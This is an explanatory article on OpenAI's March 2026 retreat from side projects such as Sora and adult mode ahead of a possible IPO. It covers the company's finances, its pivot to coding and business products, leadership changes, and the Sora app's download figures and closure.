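# OpenAI's March 2026 retreat from side projects ahead of a possible IPO

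## OpenAI, its products and its finances before March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, decided to focus on coding tools, business customers and productivity software. Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told a staff meeting that the company was pausing what she called "side quests", according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* says that The Wall Street Journal reported on the meeting on March 16 and that CNBC worked from a partial transcript. On March 24 OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) says the closure would cover the phone app, the website and the API, through which outside developers pay to use the model in their own software. On March 26 the company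 said it had put "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting for erotic conversation, on hold indefinitely, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and reporters soon connected the cuts with that sale. BTW Media pointed out, however, that the company's official notice on Sora does not attribute the closure to a stock listing or to infrastructure costs. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) noted that the listing had yet to take place in early December 2026.

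### How OpenAI earns and spends money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research lab and released ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), described how the business grew from there. Individuals pay for subscriptions, and companies buy workplace subscriptions with some usage-based charges. Developers pay for the API based on usage. Advertising and shopping are meant to help pay for the free version of ChatGPT.

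Advertising was a very new source of income. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, and in December 2025 OpenAI had not yet tried to sell ads there, the Associated Press (2025) reported. By late January it was showing ads to some users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without any growth in users.

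Friar gave OpenAI's revenue as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. These figures are annualized, meaning that recent sales are scaled up to a full year. Because sales were growing quickly, the 2025 figure is well above the $13.07 billion OpenAI booked that year. According to Landymore, the annualized figures also include a forecast, because OpenAI adds projected customer usage to its income from active subscriptions.

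OpenAI's largest cost is compute, the computing power that AI models need, which comes mostly from AI chips in data centers. A training run, which produces a new model, is expensive and takes up large numbers of chips for weeks or months. Answering each request with the finished model, which is called inference, uses more compute.

This second cost sets the business apart from ordinary software. According to VKTR, an accounting software company can often add customers without its infrastructure costs rising as fast, whereas an AI company pays again for each question, image or API call. The usual measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Sevilla and colleagues put OpenAI's at about 30% in late 2025, compared with 60–80% for a typical software company.

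Their calculation covers August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model, and counts everything the company sold in those months:

- Revenue came to about $6 billion and inference to about $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion.
- Staff, marketing and administration took roughly another $1.7 billion, so OpenAI about broke even before research costs. A deal that hands around 20% of revenue to Microsoft, its early backer, probably pushed it into loss.
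- Research and development had cost about $5 billion in just the four months before GPT-5 came out. The model did not earn that back before its successor replaced it.

These are outside estimates based on press reports, and Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of four months of research is arbitrary. They don't think the result shows that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since the research feeds into later models and a good model attracts customers and capital.

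The Information reported that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, below the 46% the company had forecast for the year. According to The Decoder, demand exceeded expectations, OpenAI had to buy more expensive computing capacity at short notice, and its inference costs quadrupled over the year.

Counting only the server costs of paying users, OpenAI kept about 70% of its revenue in October 2025, up from about 35% in January 2024, according to internal figures summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins*. The free version seems to account for most of the difference between 70% and 33%. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40–50% of the more than $8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference in 2025. A popular free feature could therefore be a financial problem for OpenAI, which is rarely the case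 for a software company.

OpenAI's full accounts became public only in June 2026, three months after the cuts. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gave figures from audited documents that the Financial Times had verified. OpenAI's executives would have known the broad picture much earlier.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
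| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Loss from operations | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Headlines reported that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025. That figure includes the effect of a $41.55 billion accounting charge from revaluing investors' rights in the year OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company. TechSpot rightly calls the figure somewhat misleading, and the operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better guide to how the business was doing. About half of the year's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, and Zitron believes the largest part of that was for training models.

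In the audited figures, revenue less cost of revenue rose from about 28% of revenue in 2024 to 43% in 2025, whereas The Information reported a fall in margins. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counted the compute for free users as a marketing expense in 2025 but not in 2024, which would make the 2025 margin look higher and may explain the discrepancy. Either way, research cost more than the company's entire revenue.

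### The expansion of 2025

While these losses grew, OpenAI kept adding products. Rumage (2026), in *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, drew up an inventory the month after the cuts. It is a journalist's list, made with hindsight, and OpenAI never published one of its own. The main entries, with the dates on which OpenAI launched or announced them, are these:

- **January 2025:** a new robotics program, years after OpenAI had closed its first one.
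- **May 2025:** a "family" of AI devices, to be developed with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, whose startup OpenAI bought.
- **September 2025:** Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Walmart, Etsy sellers and Shopify merchants inside ChatGPT, and a jobs platform planned for mid-2026.
- **September 30, 2025:** the Sora app, a social network for AI-generated clips, together with the Sora 2 model behind it. The first Sora model dated from early 2024.
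- **October 2025:** Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in.
- **January 2026:** ChatGPT Health, which connects ChatGPT to a user's medical records and wellness apps.

Some of these were far from earning anything. Ive said in November 2025 that the first device would be available in less than two years. The Decoder reported that OpenAI forecast $100 million in 2026 revenue from hardware and other "new products", about half a percent of the annualized revenue that Friar reported for 2025.

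The variety had a lot to do with how OpenAI chose its projects. Simo described the process approvingly in *Joining OpenAI at 10*, a post for the company's tenth birthday in December 2025. "Direction comes from the bottom up", she wrote, and OpenAI did not follow the usual cycle of product roadmaps. Researchers pursued what interested them, small groups formed around whatever showed promise, and products came out of the results. Sora began as a way for AI to learn physics, and the idea for the app came when staff saw that Sora 2 could make attractive videos with matching sound. ChatGPT's shopping agent similarly grew out of "deep research", a tool that spends minutes working through a long question.

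Calvin French-Owen, a former engineer, had given a comparable account that summer after a little over a year at the company. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes a passage in which he says that most ideas for improving models started as small experiments, and the promising ones went into bigger training runs. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people while he was there. Gizmodo's article on his account described a company where a viral post on X could influence what staff built next.

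Both witnesses had worked inside OpenAI, and one had already left, so their account of where ideas came from is probably fair. Simo's post does not cover how OpenAI divided chips and money among existing projects, which matters most for explaining the cuts. She did say that people at OpenAI often debated whether even a widely successful product "would be a distraction from our mission".

### The "code red" of December 2025

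Before Simo published that post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told staff to focus. In a memo on December 1, 2025, he declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the memo cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI ranks urgency internally as yellow, orange or red, and had earlier declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. Altman postponed work on advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) for health and shopping.

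OpenAI's immediate worry was Google, whose Gemini 3 model had won wide praise in November 2025. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, according to *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025). ChatGPT was still well ahead, with more than 800 million users a week, but visits to its website had fallen in November, the second monthly decline of 2025. The article also reported rumors that many of OpenAI's large training runs in 2025 had produced models no better than the previous ones.

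OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks and end in late January with a second big product update. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on December 11 and an image generator on December 16. It is hard to say how much the code red contributed to these releases. Simo told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months and that its timing was not directly connected to the code red, though the extra resources had helped.

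Some people inside the company seem to have welcomed the order. One employee who worked on ChatGPT and coding products told Fortune that "we were starting to get distracted before". The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said publicly that being made to focus was "actually quite refreshing" for a company "doing a bazillion things" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). The complaint that OpenAI was spread too thin was therefore at least three months old when Simo made it in March.

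The two orders had different aims, however. The December order protected ChatGPT, a consumer product, by delaying projects that OpenAI was counting on for revenue. It was also temporary, and in January ads reached some users and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Business customers were a secondary theme, although Lightcap did identify a gap in what OpenAI offered them. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to office workers and the API to developers, he said, but lacked products in between, such as coding assistants that employees can direct and that have access to their company's code.

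### What going public involves

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Before an IPO, a company can choose which investors see its accounts. To list in the United States, it must file a prospectus with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and publish it before the sale. The prospectus describes the business, includes audited accounts and lists the risks to investors. After the listing, the company reports its results every quarter.

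Nolan (2026) pointed out in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* that going public would mean OpenAI disclosing much more about its finances and how quickly it was using up cash. It might also have to say more about the risks of its products, while facing lawsuits and regulatory pressure over psychological harm that its chatbot had allegedly caused.

Both points could count against particular projects. An app that uses a lot of compute and earns little adds to a loss that prospective shareholders will read about, and an erotic chatbot is awkward to explain in a list of risks. This is only an inference about incentives. Companies do not normally publish a profit or loss for each app, and closing one might barely reduce an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Investors might care more about a clear account of what the company sells, and to whom, than about the money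 saved.

Losses alone do not prevent a listing. Amazon went public in 1997 and stayed unprofitable for years, though Nolan notes that it was not burning billions of dollars a year then. OpenAI had said it did not expect to make a profit until 2030. Its internal forecasts suggested it would need about $200 billion in revenue by that year to do so, according to Search Engine Land, roughly ten times the annualized figure for 2025. HSBC thought revenue might reach $213 billion by 2030 but still projected a funding shortfall of $207 billion.

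On January 29, 2026, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was preparing for a fourth-quarter listing and had begun informal talks with banks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team* summarizes the story. OpenAI had hired Ajmere Dale as chief accounting officer and Cynthia Gaylor, a finance executive, to oversee investor relations. Its executives worried privately that Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models, would list first. Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

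The Journal cautioned that a listing by the end of the year would be difficult, and the talks were informal and not binding. OpenAI's hiring of people to run its accounts and deal with shareholders is stronger evidence that it was preparing to list, and came at least six weeks before the March staff meeting. Altman had mixed feelings, saying that running a public company would be exciting in some ways and "really annoying" in others. The Journal expected him to hand some of his duties to Simo as the preparations continued.

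## The March staff meeting and the new priorities

Simo previewed a new strategy at a company-wide meeting about six weeks after the first report of a fourth-quarter listing. CNBC placed the meeting in the week before The Wall Street Journal's story of March 16. Outsiders know of her remarks only through journalists who obtained parts of them. Arámburo noted in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that Reuters could not verify the Journal's story. But Simo publicly defended the change of direction within days, so there is little reason to doubt the substance of the story.

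### What Simo told staff

The Journal reported that Simo warned staff against missing the company's chance because they were "distracted by side quests". She added that OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* traces the "side quests" quotation to remarks the Journal had seen. The Information also used the phrase when summarizing her message in its own report on the meeting.

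After the meeting, Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still reviewing which areas of OpenAI to scale back and expected to tell staff in the coming weeks. Altman quickly denied rumors that the hardware operation might close, according to The Information.

Simo also told staff to treat Anthropic's success as a "wake-up call" and, in remarks known only in paraphrase, urged OpenAI to regain its lead among developers and business customers. She then compared the situation with the emergency of the previous December. "We are very much acting as if it's a code red," she said, but she doubted that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense". She seems to have wanted the same urgency as in December without another formal alarm. CTech's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* gives the full remark. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and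 Atlas browser* (2026) omits the beginning of her second sentence, which makes her appear to favor declaring codes.

According to PYMNTS, CNBC quoted Simo from a partial transcript as saying that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses. Simo said the company would turn its customers into high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". PYMNTS does not put "high-compute users" in quotation marks, so the phrase could be Simo's own or a close paraphrase.

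### Why OpenAI wanted "high-compute users"

High-compute users are people who give the software long tasks, such as having an agent spend an hour going through a company's files, writing a report and correcting it. These tasks take far more computing power than a short question to ChatGPT, and OpenAI was betting that such users, or their employers, would pay a lot more.

Friar had already argued that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster in earlier years with more compute. But heavy use by people who don't pay mostly adds to costs.

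Figures that OpenAI (2026) published on March 31, when it announced a $122 billion funding round, show the size of the opportunity. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so only about one user in eighteen paid for a subscription. The company took in $2 billion a month, more than 40% of it from businesses. That leaves less than $1.2 billion from consumers, or about $1.30 a month for each weekly user. This rough average combines subscribers with people who pay nothing, but it explains why Simo might look for growth in what existing users do with ChatGPT as well as in finding new ones.

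In its announcement, OpenAI said that people who were used to ChatGPT at home would want it at work, where their employers could buy subscriptions and pay for additional use. The plan therefore still depended on ChatGPT's popularity with consumers, even though reporters often described it as a move away from them.

### Codex and business customers

Codex was the clearest example of the kind of product OpenAI wanted. It had more than two million weekly users by the time of the Journal's story, about four times as many as in January, according to an X post by Simo cited in Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. On March 31 OpenAI said the number had grown fivefold in three months and that usage was growing by more than 70% a month, but it gave no separate revenue figure for Codex. Codex's users equaled only about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly audience,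 so in March it mattered mainly for its growth and for how much work each user gave it.

Codex was also spreading beyond programmers. In March The Decoder guessed that uses other than coding were still in the low single digits as a percentage of the total. By June 2, knowledge workers made up roughly 20% of more than five million weekly users, according to OpenAI figures relayed by the business blog Digital Applied (2026). On July 9 OpenAI again gave the total as more than five million, including over a million people who used Codex for work outside software development. If growth had continued at 70% a month, the total would have been about 11 million by then, so either growth had slowed considerably or OpenAI was repeating an old number.

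Business sales as a whole were much larger. They made up more than 40% of $2 billion in monthly revenue in March, or over $800 million, and OpenAI expected them to equal consumer revenue by the end of 2026. Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, writes that the Financial Times still put the business share at roughly 40% in June, from two million customers. The figures are too rounded to rule out progress, but they don't show a rapid shift in the first few months.

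Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, objected to the idea that the company was abandoning consumers in favor of businesses. In an April interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said OpenAI's top two applications were a personal assistant that knows its user's goals and an AI that can carry out difficult tasks. Consumer uses such as creative expression and entertainment ranked lower. On this account, ChatGPT was as central as Codex, and Sora lost its place because of its purpose and the separate technology it needed.

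### The joint venture with private equity firms

Selling AI models to large companies requires people who can connect the models to the customer's systems and show staff how to use them. OpenAI had begun placing engineers with consulting firms and corporate partners to do this, according to Quartz. It also wanted to set up a separate company for this work, with money from private equity firms.

The talks became public on the same day as the "side quests" story. OpenAI was negotiating with firms including TPG, Brookfield and Bain Capital, people familiar with the matter said in a report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). The investors would put about $4 billion into the venture, valuing it at roughly $10 billion before the investment. Simo posted that day that OpenAI was "building a deployment arm", but she did not confirm the partners or the sums.

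Private equity firms own many companies and can encourage them to buy from a particular supplier. LexisNexis' *OpenAI courts private equity to join enterprise AI venture, sources say* describes a plan to distribute OpenAI's business products to the investors' companies and beyond. The investors would get help for businesses that AI might otherwise damage. Midsized firms are especially attractive customers because they often lack the expertise to adopt AI on their own, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026).

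The terms were generous to the investors. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, gave these details in April:

- OpenAI would invest $500 million at the start and could add another $1 billion later.
- Outside investors would contribute $4 billion in total.
- OpenAI committed itself to giving them a return of 17.5% a year for five years.
- OpenAI would keep control through shares with extra voting rights.

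Before compounding, 17.5% of $4 billion is $700 million a year. The venture would have to earn that much from its customers, or OpenAI might have to find the money elsewhere. That is a lot to pay for access to customers, especially for a company with OpenAI's losses, and it suggests OpenAI thought ordinary sales would be too slow.

OpenAI confirmed in early May that it had completed the deal for the venture, now called The Deployment Company, according to The Next Web. The deal raised more than $4 billion from 19 investors. Axios reported that Anthropic was meanwhile pursuing a $1.5 billion venture of its own with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs.

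### From "superapp" to ChatGPT Work

On March 19 OpenAI confirmed another Journal report, that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser in one desktop "superapp". Simo told staff in a memo that OpenAI was "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks", and that this had slowed the company down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted (Reuters, 2026, citing the Journal). Employees had also told the Journal that reporting lines were confusing, and that the Sora team was part of the research department although it was releasing one of the company's best-known products.

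Brockman described to Kantrowitz a single application for conversation, programming and office work, with a shared memory of what the user had said before. The user could ask it to do anything the computer can do, from changing a laptop's settings to working on a spreadsheet. A built-in browser would let the AI use websites while the user watched.

Most of the work was on the "harness", the software that gives an AI model information, lets it use tools and returns the results so that it can choose the next step. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses for its products, and Brockman wanted to replace them with one. A version for finance or law would then need only a small plugin, and an improvement to the harness would help every product. OpenAI would start from the Codex app, which already contained a general harness as well as an agent that could write code.

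The design would match a competitor more than it would set OpenAI apart, since Anthropic already offered its chatbot, its coding agent Claude Code and its office agent Cowork in one desktop application. An agent mode that OpenAI had tried in ChatGPT the previous year reportedly lost most of its users because people did not know what it was for. Brockman admitted that Codex was still hard for non-programmers to use, since setting it up could produce errors that only a developer would understand.

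OpenAI carried out the reorganization in stages. On May 16 it merged the teams for ChatGPT, Codex and the API into one product group, according to Digital Applied. On June 2 it introduced Codex plugins for six types of job and said Codex was coming to the ChatGPT app. A few days later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was about to redesign ChatGPT's website and mobile app, adding coding tools, image generation and applications from partners such as Canva and Booking.com. According to Ars Technica's *“Chat is dead”: OpenAI preps overhaul of ChatGPT* (2026), more than a dozen current and former employees had described the wider reorganization, and executives expected the new products to increase revenue.

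OpenAI released the result on July 9 as ChatGPT Work, an agent inside ChatGPT that uses Codex technology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes what it does. A user states a goal, such as turning customer research into a marketing campaign, and connects the programs that hold the relevant material. The agent divides the job into steps and can work for hours, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. It can also repeat a task on a schedule or respond to an event, such as a new message from a colleague.

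OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app on the same day and began retiring Atlas, moving its functions to a browser inside the new app and a Chrome extension. Brockman had predicted in April that the complete product would arrive within a couple of months, so it was only slightly late. The app was less unified than the word "superapp" suggests, because Chat, Work and Codex remained separate choices and OpenAI kept the old desktop program as ChatGPT Classic. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* called the Codex merger confusing.

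The pricing put Simo's commercial aim into practice. More complicated tasks use up more of a customer's plan allowance. Employees who reach their limit can request more credits by explaining the project, and their company's administrators decide whether to buy them. OpenAI also made the desktop version available to free users, so many more people can try the product, but some of its new high-compute users will pay nothing.

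OpenAI said its finance team had used ChatGPT Work to cut month-end accounting and forecasting from days to hours, but the company's example of its own product doesn't establish how much other businesses would save. OpenAI kept developing the product, and it was still reducing the number of overlapping tools seven months after the staff meeting. The October 26 entry in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) records a new model for ChatGPT Work and Codex. It also explains that many business customers could no longer create custom GPTs, an older way of tailoring ChatGPT, and should use plugins instead.

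### Who was to carry out the plan

When Simo joined in 2025, OpenAI in effect divided its management in two. She ran much of the core business while Altman concentrated on research and compute, according to *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI puts a spotlight* (Hinchliffe, 2026). Brockman, who did not fit neatly into either half, reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code, according to the organization chart *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). OpenAI put him temporarily in charge of the product overhaul for the superapp and the related reorganization. Simo was to lead the sales team as it prepared to market the new app.

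Altman narrowed his duties on March 24, the day OpenAI announced the end of Sora. He gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and building data centers, as Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. The change fits a strategy that needed a lot of compute. It also meant that the safety team no longer reported directly to him at a time when OpenAI was preparing to give agents access to people's files and workplace accounts.

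The arrangement with Simo lasted only a few weeks more. On April 3 she told staff that she was taking medical leave for "several weeks" after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that affects heart rate and blood flow. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* sets out how her memo redistributed the work:

- Brockman took over the product organization.
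- Friar, the finance chief, shared oversight of business and operations with Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer.
- Lightcap gave up most of his duties as chief operating officer to Dresser. He moved to special projects, including the private equity venture, and reported to Altman.

On July 9, the day ChatGPT Work came out, Simo said that her recovery would take longer than expected and that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning full-time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*). Her reasons were medical, and her departure is not evidence of a disagreement over strategy. But it left Brockman to deliver most of the plan she had presented to staff.

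By mid-August Dresser and Lightcap were leaving as well, and OpenAI had hired Dali Rajic from the cybersecurity company Wiz to run sales. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites one unnamed source who called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Brockman publicly described them as part of a change in how the company would deploy its technology. Another source said he was by then meeting more customers and teams than ever before. The priorities remained in place, although three of the people most responsible for promoting them in the spring had left their posts.

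### Objections to narrowing the focus

On March 22, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) wrote that digging deeper into coding and productivity sounded sensible, but he thought it left OpenAI's main problem unsolved. In his view, nobody yet knew what the right user experience for AI was, or what OpenAI's competitive advantage could be. He saw the browser, the video app and the device as attempts "to find something more durable than a commodity model", meaning a model that customers could buy just as well from another company, which leaves the seller little power over the price. If Evans is right, OpenAI was giving up that search before it had found an answer.

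Simo's public defense of the superapp offers a partial answer. She wrote on X that companies go through phases of exploration and refocusing, and that when a new bet such as Codex starts to work, "it's very important to double down". Brockman made a similar argument when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by betting on its main line of text-based models. "Absolutely, yes," he replied, but a company has to choose. "The sum of random vectors is zero," he added, meaning that efforts in different directions cancel each other out. This view differs sharply from the bottom-up approach that Simo had praised in December.

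These replies justify focus, but they don't show that Codex gives OpenAI a lasting advantage. Brockman said that OpenAI had caught up with its competitors in coding and that people tended to prefer its product in direct comparisons. Even if that was true in April, a lead in quality can disappear with the next model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, the reactions Platformer collected were split between it and Anthropic's Claude Fable. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, said that both were far ahead of everything else. If so, the best models were not quite commodities, but customers could still choose between two suppliers. The best case for the superapp as an answer to Evans is probably that shared memory and connections to a company's software could make customers less willing to switch, though Anthropic could build the same features.

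Narrowing the focus may also drive away researchers whose projects lose resources. Brockman acknowledged that deciding how to allocate compute caused increasing "pain" inside OpenAI. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who is sometimes cited as an example, left in January, two months before the meeting, so his departure is at most evidence of an earlier problem.

The exits in April are more relevant. Bill Peebles, who had built Sora, left after OpenAI decided to close it. Kevin Weil left as OpenAI was moving his group, OpenAI for Science, into other research teams. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* treats their departures as inseparable from the cuts. The third executive, Srinivas Narayanan, said he wanted to spend time with his family. He had worked on ChatGPT and the API, which were close to the core of the business.

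By August, Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*. The count includes people who ran sales and data centers, so it is a poor measure of how many researchers left. Evans cites a Financial Times report from March that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, with hiring in every department. New staff can do much of the work of those who left, but someone like Peebles, who had built a whole line of research, is harder to replace if OpenAI later wants to return to it.

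## The closure of Sora and the end of the Disney deal

Peebles started that research in early 2023, when he joined OpenAI with Tim Brooks, a close friend from their doctoral studies at Berkeley. They wanted to build models that could simulate the physical world, and planned to do it by turning written descriptions into high-quality video. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026) is the fullest account of what became of their work. The Wall Street Journal published it on March 29, five days after OpenAI announced the closure, and much of its inside detail comes from unnamed sources.

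### From research demonstration to social app

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, naming it after the Japanese word for sky. The early clips, which included woolly mammoths crossing a snowy field and a woman walking down a neon-lit Tokyo street, looked real to many viewers. AI companies in the United States and China hurried to release their own video models, according to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters story published by BusinessWorld. OpenAI opened Sora to the general public in December 2024.

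The project belonged to a "world simulation" team under Aditya Ramesh, separate from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models. The team kept its work so private that some former employees called it a startup within a startup. In spring 2025 Meta tried to hire Peebles, and OpenAI gave him a raise to keep him. Soon afterwards he took charge of training a new video model, which became Sora 2, and building a consumer app around it. The timing suggests that competition for researchers helped the project, though Jin and Toonkel don't report that OpenAI offered him the app as a reason to stay.

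Altman wanted OpenAI to reshape popular culture and entertainment. Early in 2025, he asked Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, to advise a team working on a separate social network similar to X.

Staff saw the Sora app in late September 2025, days before its release, and disagreed about it. Some thought a social network designed to hold people's attention would hurt OpenAI's brand. Others worried about the safety of letting the public generate realistic video, even with guardrails.

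OpenAI released the app on September 30, for iPhones and by invitation only. A user typed a description and received a ten-second clip a few minutes later. Users could also upload their faces to appear in the clips, and Altman let people use his. Axios recalled that OpenAI had suggested Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video", referring to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The app reached the top of the US App Store within three days and passed a million downloads in less than five. OpenAI began relaxing the invitation rule in early November and released an Android version, which people installed about 470,000 times on its first day, according to the blog post *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*.

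### How many people used the app

Some accounts of Sora's decline put downloads in its best month, November 2025, at 3.3 million, while others put them at 6.1 million. Both numbers seem to come from Appfigures, which estimates app installs. Downloads don't measure how often people used the app, and they leave out people who made videos on Sora's website.

Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives monthly totals, and Sherwood News separates iPhone and Android downloads:

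| Downloads, in millions | Neowin, total | Sherwood News, iPhone | Sherwood News, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (one day) | 0.5 | included in October | not yet released |
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 2.7 | not yet released |
| November 2025 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| December 2025 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | not given | not given |

The lower figure for November is almost certainly right. Sherwood's two numbers add up to 3.3 million. *Why Sora failed*, Sacra's analysis for investors, gives the same figure, and Neowin's total is slightly different. The 6.1 million is probably a running total that somebody mistook for a monthly figure. Sherwood's iPhone downloads from the launch to the end of December come to 6.1 million, and downloads on both systems to the end of November come to about 6 million.

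The December figures don't match either. Sherwood's add up to 3.2 million, which would mean downloads hardly fell that month. Neowin's total of 2.2 million fits the 32% drop Appfigures reported, so Sherwood's Android figure may be a misprint for 0.7 million.

In November, iPhone downloads were already about 30% lower than in the launch period, but the new Android version more than made up the difference. By January, total downloads had fallen more than 60% from their peak, and Sacra estimates about one million for February. The often-cited 45% fall covers only the change from December to January.

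Jin and Toonkel report that Similarweb, another analytics firm, counted a peak of roughly one million worldwide users of the app soon after the launch and fewer than 500,000 later. They write only of "users", but *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* and the blog post on Sora's ranking describe the peak as daily active users, meaning people who open the app on a given day. The blog post dates the peak to November.

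A much larger figure circulating at the same time counted monthly rather than daily users. Sensor Tower, a third firm, estimated that 4.7 million people used Sora at least once during March, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Together, the daily and monthly estimates would mean that about one in ten of the month's users opened the app on a typical day. This comparison is rough because the firms use different methods, but it suggests that most of Sora's remaining users visited occasionally. Sora's monthly audience was about half a percent of the number of people who used ChatGPT each week.

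People were still interested in AI video when OpenAI announced Sora's closure. Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, and its weekly audience grew by 4% in the week of the announcement. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora had fallen behind competing models (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*).

Sacra attributes this partly to data. Kuaishou, Google and TikTok's owner ByteDance each run a large video platform, which supplies new clips for training models and shows what viewers like. OpenAI had to get such material through deals with companies such as Shutterstock and Disney. It was also trying to build an audience from nothing, when most people already watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok. In December TikTok had more than 18 million downloads, several times as many as Sora.

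### Deepfakes, copyrighted characters and other complaints

Some of what made the app popular also caused trouble. Its realistic videos of people "raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere", AP (2026) recalled when the app closed. OpenAI had also launched it with loose copyright rules, under which media companies had to opt out if they did not want their property in users' videos. Hollywood quickly objected, and OpenAI backed down, according to TheWrap's *RIP Sora*.

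Creative Artists Agency, which represents thousands of actors, directors and musicians, warned in October 2025 that Sora exposed artists to "significant risk". It asked whether OpenAI believed that creative professionals should be paid and credited for their work, Capital Brief reported. The Motion Picture Association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the actor Bryan Cranston also protested. Altman responded with new copyright controls and an offer to let creators earn money through the app.

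Martin Luther King Jr. became a popular subject. Users had him announce dreams about a new season of the video game Fortnite or changes to Sora's content rules. His daughter Bernice King complained that people were using his image in a demeaning way, and OpenAI paused such videos in October, according to Fortune (2025).

These restrictions may have made the app less appealing. TheWrap argues that once the protections were in place, the videos came to seem like a gimmick that was losing its novelty. The fall in iPhone downloads after October fits that explanation, but downloads of many apps fall after a heavily publicized launch, and the figures can't separate the two effects.

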